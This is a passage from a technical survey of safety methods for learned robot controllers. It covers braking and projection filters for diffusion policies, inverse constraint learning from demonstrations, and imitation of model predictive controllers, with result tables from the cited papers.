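The filter may make a policy more careful in tight spaces, and weaker policies may conflict with it less often. The policies that scored highest without a filter were sometimes the ones that relied most on pushing objects aside. Both policies did better when they executed eight actions at a time instead of sixteen, probably because shorter sequences are easier to approve and the policy gets a fresh observation sooner. An engineer who plans to use a filter should therefore choose the policy and its settings based on tests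 with the filter on.

RAIL also worked on a real arm that moved a bottle among wine glasses, but each plan took 0.42 seconds and the filter assumed that nothing else in the workspace moved. RAIL has to predict what the policy will observe after the current actions, which is easy for joint angles and object positions but hard for camera images.

### Braking along the intended path

Römer and colleagues built PACS, a filter that changes only the robot's speed, because changing its path can itself cause distribution shift. PACS converts the chunk of actions into a smooth trajectory through all the planned positions, and slows or stops the robot along that trajectory.

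Up to a thousand times a second, PACS checks whether the robot can safely follow the next short stretch of this trajectory and then come to a full stop on the same path. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed. Because people and objects can move in the meantime, the filter calculates every place they could reach, given their maximum speed and the measurement errors. For example, if a hand can move at 2 m/s and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the filter must treat everything within 40 cm of the hand as possibly occupied.

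Where no contact is allowed, the robot must stop before a person's hand could reach it. For tasks that require contact, the robot's kinetic energy must be below an injury threshold. Römer and colleagues use 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for one that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near a person's eye.

They tested PACS on three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, and counted how many of 100 runs completed each task:

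| Method | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, hand controlled directly | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No filter, PACS trajectories | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, full stop before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limited contact energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking had almost no effect on performance, since PACS did about as well as its own trajectories without a filter. But the trajectories did worse than direct control of the hand, especially on the nut task. Römer and colleagues attribute this to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles. The whole system therefore lowered performance by about 20 percentage points here, although better conversion might recover most of that. Planning a trajectory through the whole chunk was important, because a version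 that handled one action at a time averaged only 41 to 44 per cent.

The real-arm tasks were sorting blocks next to a person, taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The average success rate was 79 per cent without PACS and 80 per cent with it. The robot never violated the safety rules with PACS, but without it, the robot violated them in every run and at 56 per cent of time steps. Most of these violations may not have been collisions, because the rules also forbid the robot to move too fast when contact is possible.

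In the sorting task, 43 per cent of runs succeeded with a barrier-function filter and 80 per cent with PACS. Recorded paths showed that the barrier filter pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, which supports the concern about distribution shift. However, the gap was much smaller than in simulation, and Römer and colleagues compared PACS with only one barrier filter, so the 4 per cent may not be typical of such filters.

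*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the robot in states where the policy can see and recognise its goal. To find these states, the method shifts the demonstrated camera poses slightly, renders the view from each new pose, and compares the policy's internal image features for those views with its features for the demonstrations. When the robot nears the edge of this region, a recovery controller adjusts its actions as little as possible to keep it inside.

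In a simulated lifting task, a diffusion policy succeeded in 40–70 per cent of runs without the controller, depending on the batch, and in 98–99 per cent with it. On a real arm, the controller raised a related policy's success rate from 55–62 to 85–87 per cent. The familiar region is defined without regard to collisions, so the controller doesn't replace a filter that prevents them. The results fit the claim that policies fail more often in unfamiliar states, and that a filter can either cause or reduce these failures.

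Braking is a safe response only if the robot can remain safely where it stops. A robot arm usually can, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. Braking can also be worse than steering. At 20 m/s, the braking car cannot stop for an obstacle that appears 30 m ahead. But if it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves 2 m to the side within 0.9 seconds, after travelling only 18 m, which may be enough to avoid the obstacle.

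Stopping in front of a stationary obstacle, such as a wine glass, is safe, but the obstacle will not move away, so the robot can finish its task only if the policy proposes another path. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. For now, PACS suits moving obstacles, and RAIL is the better choice for fixed ones.

### Applying the constraint during generation

RAIL and PACS receive a finished chunk. With a diffusion policy, engineers can also apply the constraint earlier, at each denoising step. Let $D(A^j)$ be the result of an ordinary step from the noisy chunk $A^j$, and let $g(A) \le 0$ be the constraint. There are three common ways to modify the step:

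$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{guidance:}\quad & A^{j-1} = D(A^j) - s\,\nabla g(A^j) \\
\text{projection:}\quad & A^{j-1} = \Pi\left(D(A^j)\right) \\
\text{primal-dual:}\quad & A^{j-1} = D(A^j) - c_j\lambda_j\,\nabla g(A^j), \quad \lambda_{j-1} = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_j + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g(A^j)]\right\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Guidance pushes the chunk away from violations with a fixed strength $s$. Projection replaces the chunk with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. The primal-dual method also pushes the chunk away from violations, but adjusts the strength $\lambda_j$ as it runs, using step sizes $c_j$ and $\eta$. None of the three changes the policy's weights, so they can handle obstacles that were absent during training.

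Guidance does not guarantee safety, because the network's next step can undo the push. The safety classifier in the maze experiment, a form of guidance, raised safe success only from 15 to 18 per cent. Guidance can work much better when the obstacles are easier to avoid, but an engineer has to test it in each new setting.

In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025) compared projection with the primal-dual method. In a large maze, the total violation in the planned trajectories fell from 12.4 to 0.07 with the primal-dual method and to zero with projection. But projection can be slow when an optimiser has to compute it. For a simulated hopping robot, each denoising step took 0.93 seconds with projection and 0.003 seconds with the primal-dual method.

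Zhang and colleagues prove that the primal-dual method converges to a locally optimal solution as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, but the constraint applies to the average over all generated plans, so individual plans can still violate it. If half the plans clear a pillar by 10 cm and the other half cut 10 cm into it, the average is zero and the constraint holds. They note that averaging only the positive part of $g$ would fix this, because that average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. In practice, they use a smooth approximation of the positive part and a finite number of steps.

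### Constraining the finished plan

Projection at every step imposes the constraint on plans that are still mostly noise, although the robot will only execute the finished one. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that this restricts the generation process unnecessarily and makes the plans worse. Their method repeats four operations:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step.
2. Use the network to predict the finished plan from the result.
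3. Find the allowed plan that is closest to this prediction.
4. Shift the noisy plan by the difference between the two, scaled down according to how much noise remains.

After the last step, the method returns the allowed plan itself, so the output satisfies the constraint whenever the last optimisation finds a solution. Giaretta and colleagues counted how many of 100 runs were free of violations in two mazes with added obstacles and in an arm task:

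| Method | Broad maze | Narrow maze | Arm avoiding pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Guidance | 4 | 0 | 88 |
| Projection at every step | 22 | 78 | 77 |
| DiRecT | 97 | 94 | 100 |

In the narrow maze, projection was fairly safe, but its task-completion score was only 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT and 1.60 for the unconstrained planner. But DiRecT can be slow. It took 98 seconds to plan a single trajectory through the narrow maze, although it needed only 0.7 seconds in the arm task.

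Flow matching models, which turn noise into a plan by following a learned velocity field, allow a similar approach. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *UniConFlow*, add a correction to this velocity so that any violation disappears by the end of generation. Generation runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, and in one version the permitted violation is

$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{-t/(1-t)}$$

The plan has considerable freedom early on. Halfway through, it is still allowed 37 per cent of the violation permitted at the start. This limit falls to about 2 per cent at $t = 0.8$ and to zero at $t = 1$.

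Yang and colleagues contrast this with SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that applies an ordinary barrier condition throughout generation. Because generation starts from random noise, the plan usually starts outside the safe set, which makes SafeDiffuser's certificate invalid from the first step.

UniConFlow can also require the plan to obey the robot's dynamics and motor limits. Its proof assumes that at every moment, some correction satisfies all the requirements. Since the requirements can conflict, the practical version penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and its guarantee depends on further assumptions.

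### Two allowed routes, one of them familiar

A correction can satisfy the constraint and still produce a bad plan. Suppose a robot has to drive past a point where all the demonstrated paths lie between 1 and 2 m to the right of a centre line, spread evenly over that range. A box now blocks everything from 0.9 to 1.5 m to the right of the line. The robot can pass the box on the right, where half the demonstrated paths lie, or on the left, where there are none.

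A filter that moves each finished plan to the nearest allowed position leaves half the plans unchanged. Plans between 1.2 and 1.5 m move right to 1.5 m. The remaining fifth, between 1 and 1.2 m, move left to 0.9 m. This last group avoids collisions but takes the robot to a position the demonstrations don't cover, so the policy's next chunk of actions may be useless.

Projection during generation can make this worse. Random noise is centred on zero, so most plans start to the left of the box and have to move right during denoising. If a step takes a plan from 0.85 to 1.1 m, projection returns it to 0.9 m. The plan can cross only if a single step carries it beyond 1.2 m. Otherwise it stays on the unfamiliar side.

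DiRecT largely avoids this problem because the network's early prediction of the finished plan is close to the average demonstration, at 1.5 m. But its optimiser still chooses the nearest allowed plan, so it would again move a later prediction of 1.1 m to the left.

For this box, drawing several plans and discarding the unsafe ones would be enough. Each draw has a 50 per cent chance of passing safely on the right, so five draws include at least one safe plan 97 per cent of the time. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind RAIL, uses a more efficient version of this idea, called JM2D. At each denoising step, JM2D generates several possible finished plans and stopping manoeuvres. It gives every unsafe combination a weight of zero and moves the noisy plan and manoeuvre towards the weighted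 average of the rest. The candidate plans come from the policy itself, so the unfamiliar route has little influence.

Jung and colleagues tested a case like the box, in which plans came from a ring-shaped region and a constraint allowed only a small part of it. Projection made all 64 plans valid, but 31 were far outside the training data. JM2D produced 60 plans that were both valid and similar to the data.

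Choosing the plan and the stopping manoeuvre together also reduces conflict with a safety filter. In a maze with thickened walls, JM2D, which chooses them together, had a safe success rate of 94 per cent with interventions at 24 per cent of steps, compared with 90 per cent and 52 per cent for RAIL. When the stopping planner could accelerate only in certain directions, RAIL's safe success rate fell to 60–62 per cent, while JM2D's was 76–88 per cent. RAIL rejects its one finished plan if the planner cannot stop after it, whereas JM2D looks for a plan after which the planner can stop.

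JM2D cannot help if the policy never generates an allowed plan. If the box extended from 0.9 to 2.1 m, it would block every familiar route, and the robot would have to stop or try an unfamiliar one. Even when a familiar route exists, the weighted sampling does not guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraint, so Jung and colleagues still pass unsafe results to an optimiser.

### What the guarantees cover

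These methods guarantee different things, each under its own conditions:

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL, PACS | The robot can always stop safely | An accurate robot model, correct limits on obstacle motion, and a safe stopping plan at the start |
| Guidance | Nothing | – |
| Projection at every step | The plan satisfies the constraint | A successful projection at the last step |
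| Primal-dual updates | Plans satisfy the constraint on average | Unlimited denoising steps and further mathematical conditions |
| DiRecT | The plan satisfies the constraint | A solution to the last optimisation |
| UniConFlow | The plan satisfies the constraint and the robot's dynamics | An accurate model and a valid correction at every moment |
| JM2D without a filter | Nothing | – |

Projection depends on the optimiser finding a solution, which it may not do when the allowed region is not convex. An MPC used for projection may find no feasible plan in the available time if the diffusion model gives it a poor starting point (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026). *D-SafeMPC* therefore uses guidance to improve the starting point, then has the MPC correct the plan during the second half of denoising.

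They tested this method on a simulated arm in one setting with fixed obstacles and three with moving ones. It reached the goal safely in 80 per cent of runs with fixed obstacles and in 88 to 100 per cent with moving ones. The best variants of an earlier method, which used MPC without guidance, did so in 90 per cent of runs with fixed obstacles and 60 to 80 per cent with moving ones. Guidance alone reached the goal in every run with fixed obstacles, but safely in only 5 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 runs. The planner also knew in advance how the obstacles would move, which makes the problem much easier than the one PACS addresses.

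Even when a plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, the robot's actual motion may violate them. In a test with a simulated swimming robot, Zhang and colleagues used a separate network to choose the actions needed to follow the planned states. Plans made with projection had no violations, but executing them produced a total violation of 0.61, compared with 1.12 without constraints. The primal-dual plans had a small violation of 0.17, but executing them produced only 0.02, much less than executing the projected plans.

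A plan can satisfy the constraint and still end just before an unavoidable crash. The MPC that Sayar and colleagues use has no terminal condition to prevent this. An engineer could add one to the constraint, or attach a stopping plan afterwards as RAIL does.

Commercial driverless cars also check finished trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from its generative driving model. This layer is also AI-based and monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes (Waymo, 2026). A learned checker can be wrong, so its value depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the driving model. If the driving model proposed a dangerous trajectory once in 1,000 attempts and the checker independently missed one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous trajectory would pass the check once in a million attempts.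 If both had learned from similar data and misjudged the same rare situations, the risk could be much closer to one in 1,000.

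## What demonstrations reveal about the constraint

So far, every constraint has come from an engineer who wrote it down, for example as a distance or an energy limit, or from people who labelled failures in images, but often nobody has done either. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever its task. A human helper would know this without being told, so the robot's owner could easily forget to specify it.

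Safe demonstrations contain some information about the constraint. If an expert always steers a robot around a rug when the direct route crosses it, the rug may be unsafe to cross. Inverse constraint learning looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up a higher reward. It therefore requires both the demonstrations and a known reward, such as how quickly the robot reaches its goal.

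### A game between two algorithms

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One algorithm looks for a policy with a high reward, and the other looks for a constraint that this policy violates more than the expert does:

1. Start with a candidate constraint, such as one that forbids nothing.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward that violates the current constraint no more than the expert does.
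3. Choose a new constraint that penalises the policies found so far as much as possible relative to the expert.
4. Return to step 2.

Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected total of the penalty $c$ over an episode under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert. Apart from a term that keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly, step 3 chooses

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{j=1}^{i}\left[J(\pi_j, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\right]$$

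In the rug example, the first policy drives straight across the rug, so the new constraint penalises the middle. The next policy might cross a corner, and the penalty then spreads to that corner.

Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of these constraints yields a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but not that the expert is optimal. Step 2 requires a simulator, but the simulator does not have to include the constraint.

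### Several tasks, one constraint

The guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. A single trip around the rug leaves most of the floor unvisited, and two constraints that differ only on the unvisited floor fit the demonstration equally well. Reinforcement learning also often encourages random exploration, so the learner may visit every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then forbids everything the expert did not do, so the robot could repeat its trip but do little else.

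Demonstrations of other tasks in the same room narrow down what the constraint could be. If one trip ends at the window and another at the bookcase, the constraint must allow every part of the floor that either trip crosses. Kim and colleagues therefore give each task its own reward and look for one constraint that explains all the demonstrations.

Identifying the constraint exactly can take a very large number of tasks. One sufficient condition requires a distinct expert policy for every combination of state and action. No policy can be a mixture of the others, and each must earn less reward than it could without the constraint. A room divided into 100 squares, with four possible moves in each, would need 400 such policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal and instead prove a guarantee that holds on average over new tasks from the same source.

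One test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten didn't work either, but a single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly reproduced the maze.

### Where failure is already certain

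If experts drive the braking car towards the wall in every safe way, the recordings will show it 30 m away at 10 m/s but never at 20 m/s, because at that speed it could not stop in time. The learned constraint therefore forbids being 30 m away at 20 m/s, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the set of failures itself. An expert who never fails also never enters the tube. The constraints "never fail" and "never enter the tube" therefore permit the same behaviour, and no collection of safe demonstrations can distinguish them.

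The rest of the proof compares an unconstrained learner that visits every state with an expert that visits every state outside the tube. If $\rho(s)$ measures how often each of them visits state $s$, the best classifier for separating them is

$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

Inside the tube, $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ is zero and $c$ is infinite. Everywhere else $c$ is finite, so one round of the game recovers the tube exactly.

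A constraint learned from demonstrations is more useful than a map of obstacles because it rules out the whole backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. A condition on the next state therefore accounts for the long horizon. Nobody has to specify the failures or compute the tube on a grid.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars near a round obstacle, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. From about 200 demonstrations per car, they learned constraints that resembled the true tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car could avoid the obstacle from almost anywhere, so its tube was nearly the obstacle itself. They suggest that earlier research seemed to recover the failure states because it mostly used agile systems.

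The result also depends on which quantities the constraint can use. Careful drivers creep up to the wall, so a constraint based on distance alone can forbid only the wall itself. The maze constraint used only the robot's position, which may help explain why it reproduced the walls. Such a constraint transfers more easily to other machines, but it doesn't account for stopping distance.

### Constraints learned on another machine

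A tube learned from one machine can be wrong for another. Suppose a lorry can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², half the car's maximum. At 20 m/s the lorry needs 80 m to stop, so a constraint learned from lorry drivers would keep the car 80 m from the wall at that speed, when 40 m is enough.

Applying the car's constraint to the lorry is dangerous if a filter checks only the next state. The filter would let the lorry continue at 20 m/s until it was about 40 m from the wall, and even under full braking the lorry would then hit the wall at about 14 m/s. To be safe, an engineer has to treat the car's tube as a set of failure states and calculate the lorry's own tube around it. Qadri and colleagues warn that this can forbid more than necessary, although in this example it gives the correct distance, 80 m.

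They suggest recovering the failures themselves by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the car and the lorry, this would return the car's tube, because it lies inside the lorry's. The overlap gets close to the wall only if one of the vehicles can stop almost instantly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for rewards. Its method first cycles through the available dynamics, then chooses those that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which substantially lowers the number of demonstrations needed. A similar strategy might work for constraints, but the paper's guarantee covers only rewards.

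### From safe demonstrations to safer policies

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, turn the inferred constraint into a safety filter. They need the system's dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. In simulation, they run this controller, changing its actions where the current constraint requires it, and retrain the constraint to separate the resulting states from the expert's. The final constraint labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and these labels train a barrier function. The table compares this barrier function with one trained on the true labels:

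| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The two are not comparable on the quadrotor, although Yang and Sibai describe them that way. A slower version of their training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 per cent, still six times the rate with true labels. The method did far better, though, than one that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as the edge of safety, which crashed the quadrotor in 75 per cent of runs. The demonstrations also suited the method unusually well, because the experts were programs that followed the same reference controller and deviated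 from it only for safety.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) addresses systems whose dynamics are unknown. It learns a dynamics model from the safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher reward. If the expert was optimal, such a trajectory must violate a constraint, so the method gets examples of violations without a machine having to carry them out. In simulation, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. However, a trajectory may look better only because the model is wrong, and the method would then infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

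SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, never infers an explicit constraint. It combines trial and error with 40 safe human demonstrations per task. A classifier estimates how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In familiar states the learner receives the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones mostly a penalty. Training also discourages it from valuing actions in unfamiliar states more highly than the expert's actions in a matched demonstrated state. The table compares SafeQIL with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without demonstrations:

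| Simulated task | Safety cost, no demonstrations | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, no demonstrations | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

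SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 92 per cent, but the human demonstrators had no safety cost and earned more reward in three of the four tasks. During training, the learner also has to act in the environment, where it can violate the constraint. In a test on the first task, removing the limit on the value of unfamiliar states lowered the average cost to 29.0, although the results varied much more between training runs. The limit therefore seems to make training more consistent, but there is little evidence that it makes the average policy safer.

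### Learning from unsafe examples

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses examples of what to avoid, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. It requires a small set of these "non-preferred" trajectories and a large unlabelled set in which task performance is good but safety varies. It does not require rewards, safety costs or further interaction with the environment.

OSIL trains a network to assign a cost to each state and action. If $C_N$ and $C_U$ are the total costs of a non-preferred and an unlabelled trajectory, training raises

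$$P(\text{non-preferred is worse}) = \frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N} + e^{C_U}}$$

Some unlabelled trajectories are just as unsafe, but the comparison is right on average. A second network then predicts the total future cost of an action, and the policy learns to imitate the unlabelled data while keeping this prediction low. The prediction covers many steps, as a safety value does, but it estimates the expected cost rather than the worst case.

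On six simulated tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8. It was about as safe as a method with access to the true rewards and costs. In one navigation task, its performance gradually worsened as they reduced the number of non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5.

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine a careful expert, who may be slow, with a fast one, who may be unsafe. They also use unlabelled trajectories to learn how actions change the state. Let $d_\pi$, $d_S$ and $d_P$ describe how often the policy, the safe expert and the fast expert visit each combination of state and action. DexDICE aims to solve

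$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\Vert\, d_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

The policy should resemble the fast expert as closely as possible while using only combinations that the safe expert also uses, however rarely. For example, if the careful driver took a quick route on one trip in ten, the policy may take it every time.

With ten trajectories from each expert, DexDICE kept the average safety cost within the limit in 31 of 38 simulated tasks and had the highest reward of the safe methods in 19. A similar method that also imitated how often the safe expert took each action was about as safe, staying within the limit in 32 tasks, but had the highest reward in only 9.

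Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot on 114 joystick runs, ten of them deliberately fast and ten deliberately careful. In ten trials, DexDICE always reached the goal, in about 17 seconds, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the careful runs succeeded eight times, took 36 seconds and was too close to an obstacle 3.8 per cent of the time. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

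An ideal DexDICE policy provably has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region if everything the safe expert does is safe and the classifier for familiar actions is accurate enough. The trained policy falls outside this guarantee because it draws its actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability.

The methods differ in the data and knowledge they need:

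| Method | Unsafe examples | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | Safe demonstrations, rewards and a simulator |
| Yang and Sibai | Simulated only | Safe demonstrations, dynamics and a reference controller |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated by a learned model | Safe, near-optimal demonstrations and usually the reward |
| SafeQIL | None, but training can cause violations | Safe demonstrations, rewards and interaction |
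| OSIL | Required | Many unlabelled trajectories with good task performance |
| DexDICE | Allowed among the fast demonstrations | Safe demonstrations and unlabelled trajectories |

### Danger or habit

Suppose the rug is harmless and the expert drives around it only out of habit. The direct route is shorter, so the policy with the highest reward crosses the rug. Because the expert never does, the learned constraint forbids crossing it. Repeating the trip does not correct this error. If the expert chose between the two routes at random, the probability of ten detours in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so ten detours make chance an unlikely explanation, but they are exactly what habit would produce.

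The proof by Qadri and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the expert visits every safe state. A driver who, for comfort, never brakes harder than 2 m/s² must start braking at least 100 m from the wall when travelling at 20 m/s. The learned constraint would forbid being any closer at that speed, as if the brakes were weak. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the constraint becomes too conservative when the expert departs from the reference controller in safe states. In their simplest experiment, the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle, and the learned constraint classified the empty space further away as unsafe.

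A learned constraint that forbids states the expert never visited mainly wastes time as long as the surroundings stay the same, because the expert's actions show how to remain within the familiar states. But it can cause a crash when something unexpected happens. Suppose a driver never uses the empty lane on the left, and a lorry suddenly blocks the road 30 m ahead. At 20 m/s, the car is too close to stop but could still change lanes. A filter that enforces the learned constraint would forbid the lane change, and the car would hit the lorry.

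Equipment can affect demonstrations in the same way as habit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent demonstrators whose controls force them to move a robot slowly and in separate stages, although the robot can move quickly and fluidly.

The best way to tell whether an expert avoids a rug because it is dangerous or out of habit is to ask for a demonstration that makes the habit inconvenient, such as fetching an object from the middle of the rug. If the expert drives onto it, the constraint cannot forbid the whole rug. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates these requests by choosing start and goal states for new demonstrations that should reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

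Without such a demonstration, SafeQIL would tend to avoid the rug because it is unfamiliar. DexDICE would be trained to avoid it even if the fast expert crossed it safely on every trip. OSIL has a better chance of learning that the rug is safe, because it learns to assign a high cost to places that appear more often in the non-preferred trajectories than in the others. If both sets cross the rug equally often, OSIL should not penalise it. But if the reckless drivers happened to cross it more often, OSIL could learn to penalise the rug even though crossing it was only a habit.

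## Optimised trajectories in place of expert data

If a robot's owner already knows that the rug is off limits, nobody has to infer it from detours. An engineer can write the rule down, and an optimiser can compute routes around the rug from anywhere in the room. Whether these routes can replace a person's demonstrations depends on what the demonstrations were needed for. Expert data supply four things:

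| What expert data supply | Example | What an optimiser needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The driver ends up in a parking space | A target or cost written by an engineer |
| Coverage of states | The recordings begin at many positions and speeds | A model of the dynamics and a list of starting states |
| Recovery from mistakes | The driver drifts towards the kerb and steers back | A model that is accurate there too, and starting states that include such mistakes |
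| Evidence of what is forbidden | The driver never crosses the flower bed | Explicit constraints |

Optimisers have an advantage over human experts in coverage and recovery. An optimiser can compute how a car travelling at 20 m/s should brake with 45 m left to stop, without anyone having to drive in that situation, and can repeat the calculation for thousands of other speeds and distances. The engineer has to supply the goal and the constraints. An optimiser told only to cross the room quickly will plan a route over the rug even if that is dangerous.

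Even the coverage of optimised trajectories is incomplete, because a solver with hard constraints returns no action once a crash is unavoidable, although braking would still soften the impact.

### Copying a model predictive controller

The most direct substitute for a human expert is a model predictive controller (MPC). Engineers run it offline on many simulated states and train a policy to copy its actions. Schoellig and colleagues report a lot of theoretical work on this approach but only a few hardware applications, such as in power electronics, robots and control units for cars.

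A program can label any simulated state, including the dangerous ones a half-trained learner reaches, so DAgger no longer puts a machine at risk. But each label may take a long time to compute. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) imitated an MPC that swings up a pendulum hanging from a motor-driven arm. The MPC plans 60 steps of 0.03 seconds to swing the pendulum up as quickly as possible, and each plan must keep the arm's angle within limits and end with the pendulum upright. Computing a plan took 0.11 seconds on average and up to 0.73 seconds, too long for a system that needs a new action every 0.03 seconds.

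De Baecke and colleagues therefore run the solver only for states where the policy seems to be going wrong. Their network predicts the next action and the time left until the pendulum is upright. When the policy is doing well, the predicted time falls by 0.03 seconds per step. If the prediction stalls or jumps, the algorithm runs the MPC from states at and shortly before that point. The network receives only the current state, so it can't produce a steady countdown by subtracting 0.03 from its previous prediction. A steady countdown is therefore good evidence that both the time estimates and the actions are right.

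This approach matched DAgger's performance in about a third of the training time and with less than half the data. It still required 1,189,320 labelled states, of which 708,312 remained after the algorithm removed redundant ones. In 1,000 simulated starts, the network and the MPC both succeeded in 91.5 per cent of cases, the network alone in 4.2 per cent and the MPC alone in 4.3 per cent. The network was a little slower to get the pendulum upright, with a median of 1.62 seconds against 1.35 for the MPC, but it can produce 1,000 actions per second on a laptop's graphics card. The network also swung up a real pendulum.

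The MPC's plans stay within the limit on the arm's angle, but the network only approximates those plans and may exceed it. De Baecke and colleagues penalise unsafe outputs during training and add a differentiable safety layer based on a control invariant set. When that set is too hard to compute, they recommend using a more cautious barrier function and building the same condition into the MPC. Otherwise, the network would learn actions that the safety layer has to change. They don't report how many constraint violations occurred in their tests, so the evidence for safety is the proof for the safety layer.

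### When two good actions average to a bad one

Optimised trajectories can contradict each other, as demonstrations from a group of human drivers can. Many problems have several equally good solutions, and solvers often stop at a local optimum, which can depend on the initial guess. Two almost identical states in front of an obstacle may then get the labels "left" and "right", and a network trained on squared error averages them and steers into the obstacle.

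In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a seven-joint robot arm, which can usually reach the same hand position in many ways. They replaced squared-error regression with a diffusion model, which can generate a batch of plans in parallel at each decision. The controller picks one by checking their constraints and costs. If the full state is unknown, it instead groups similar plans and picks one from the largest group. A slight bias towards the previous plan keeps the arm from switching between solutions at successive steps.

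The controller ran on a real arm at 250 decisions per second, more than 70 times faster than solving the MPC problem. It also succeeded more often than the solver it had learned from. This may be partly because Marquez Julbe and colleagues had removed poor local solutions from the training data.

De Baecke and colleagues keep the poor solutions because these still cover useful states, but give them less weight. An example gets less weight if its time to the goal is longer than its neighbours'. This weighting can't resolve a conflict between two equally fast routes.

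Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, stop copying actions altogether. They use the MPC's value function $V(x)$, the lowest cost it can achieve from state $x$. Passing the pillar on the left and passing it on the right are different actions, but if they are equally good they have the same cost, so there is nothing to average. One network learns $V$ from solved problems. A second network, the policy, then learns to minimise

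$$\ell(x, \pi_\theta(x)) + V\big(f(x, \pi_\theta(x))\big)$$

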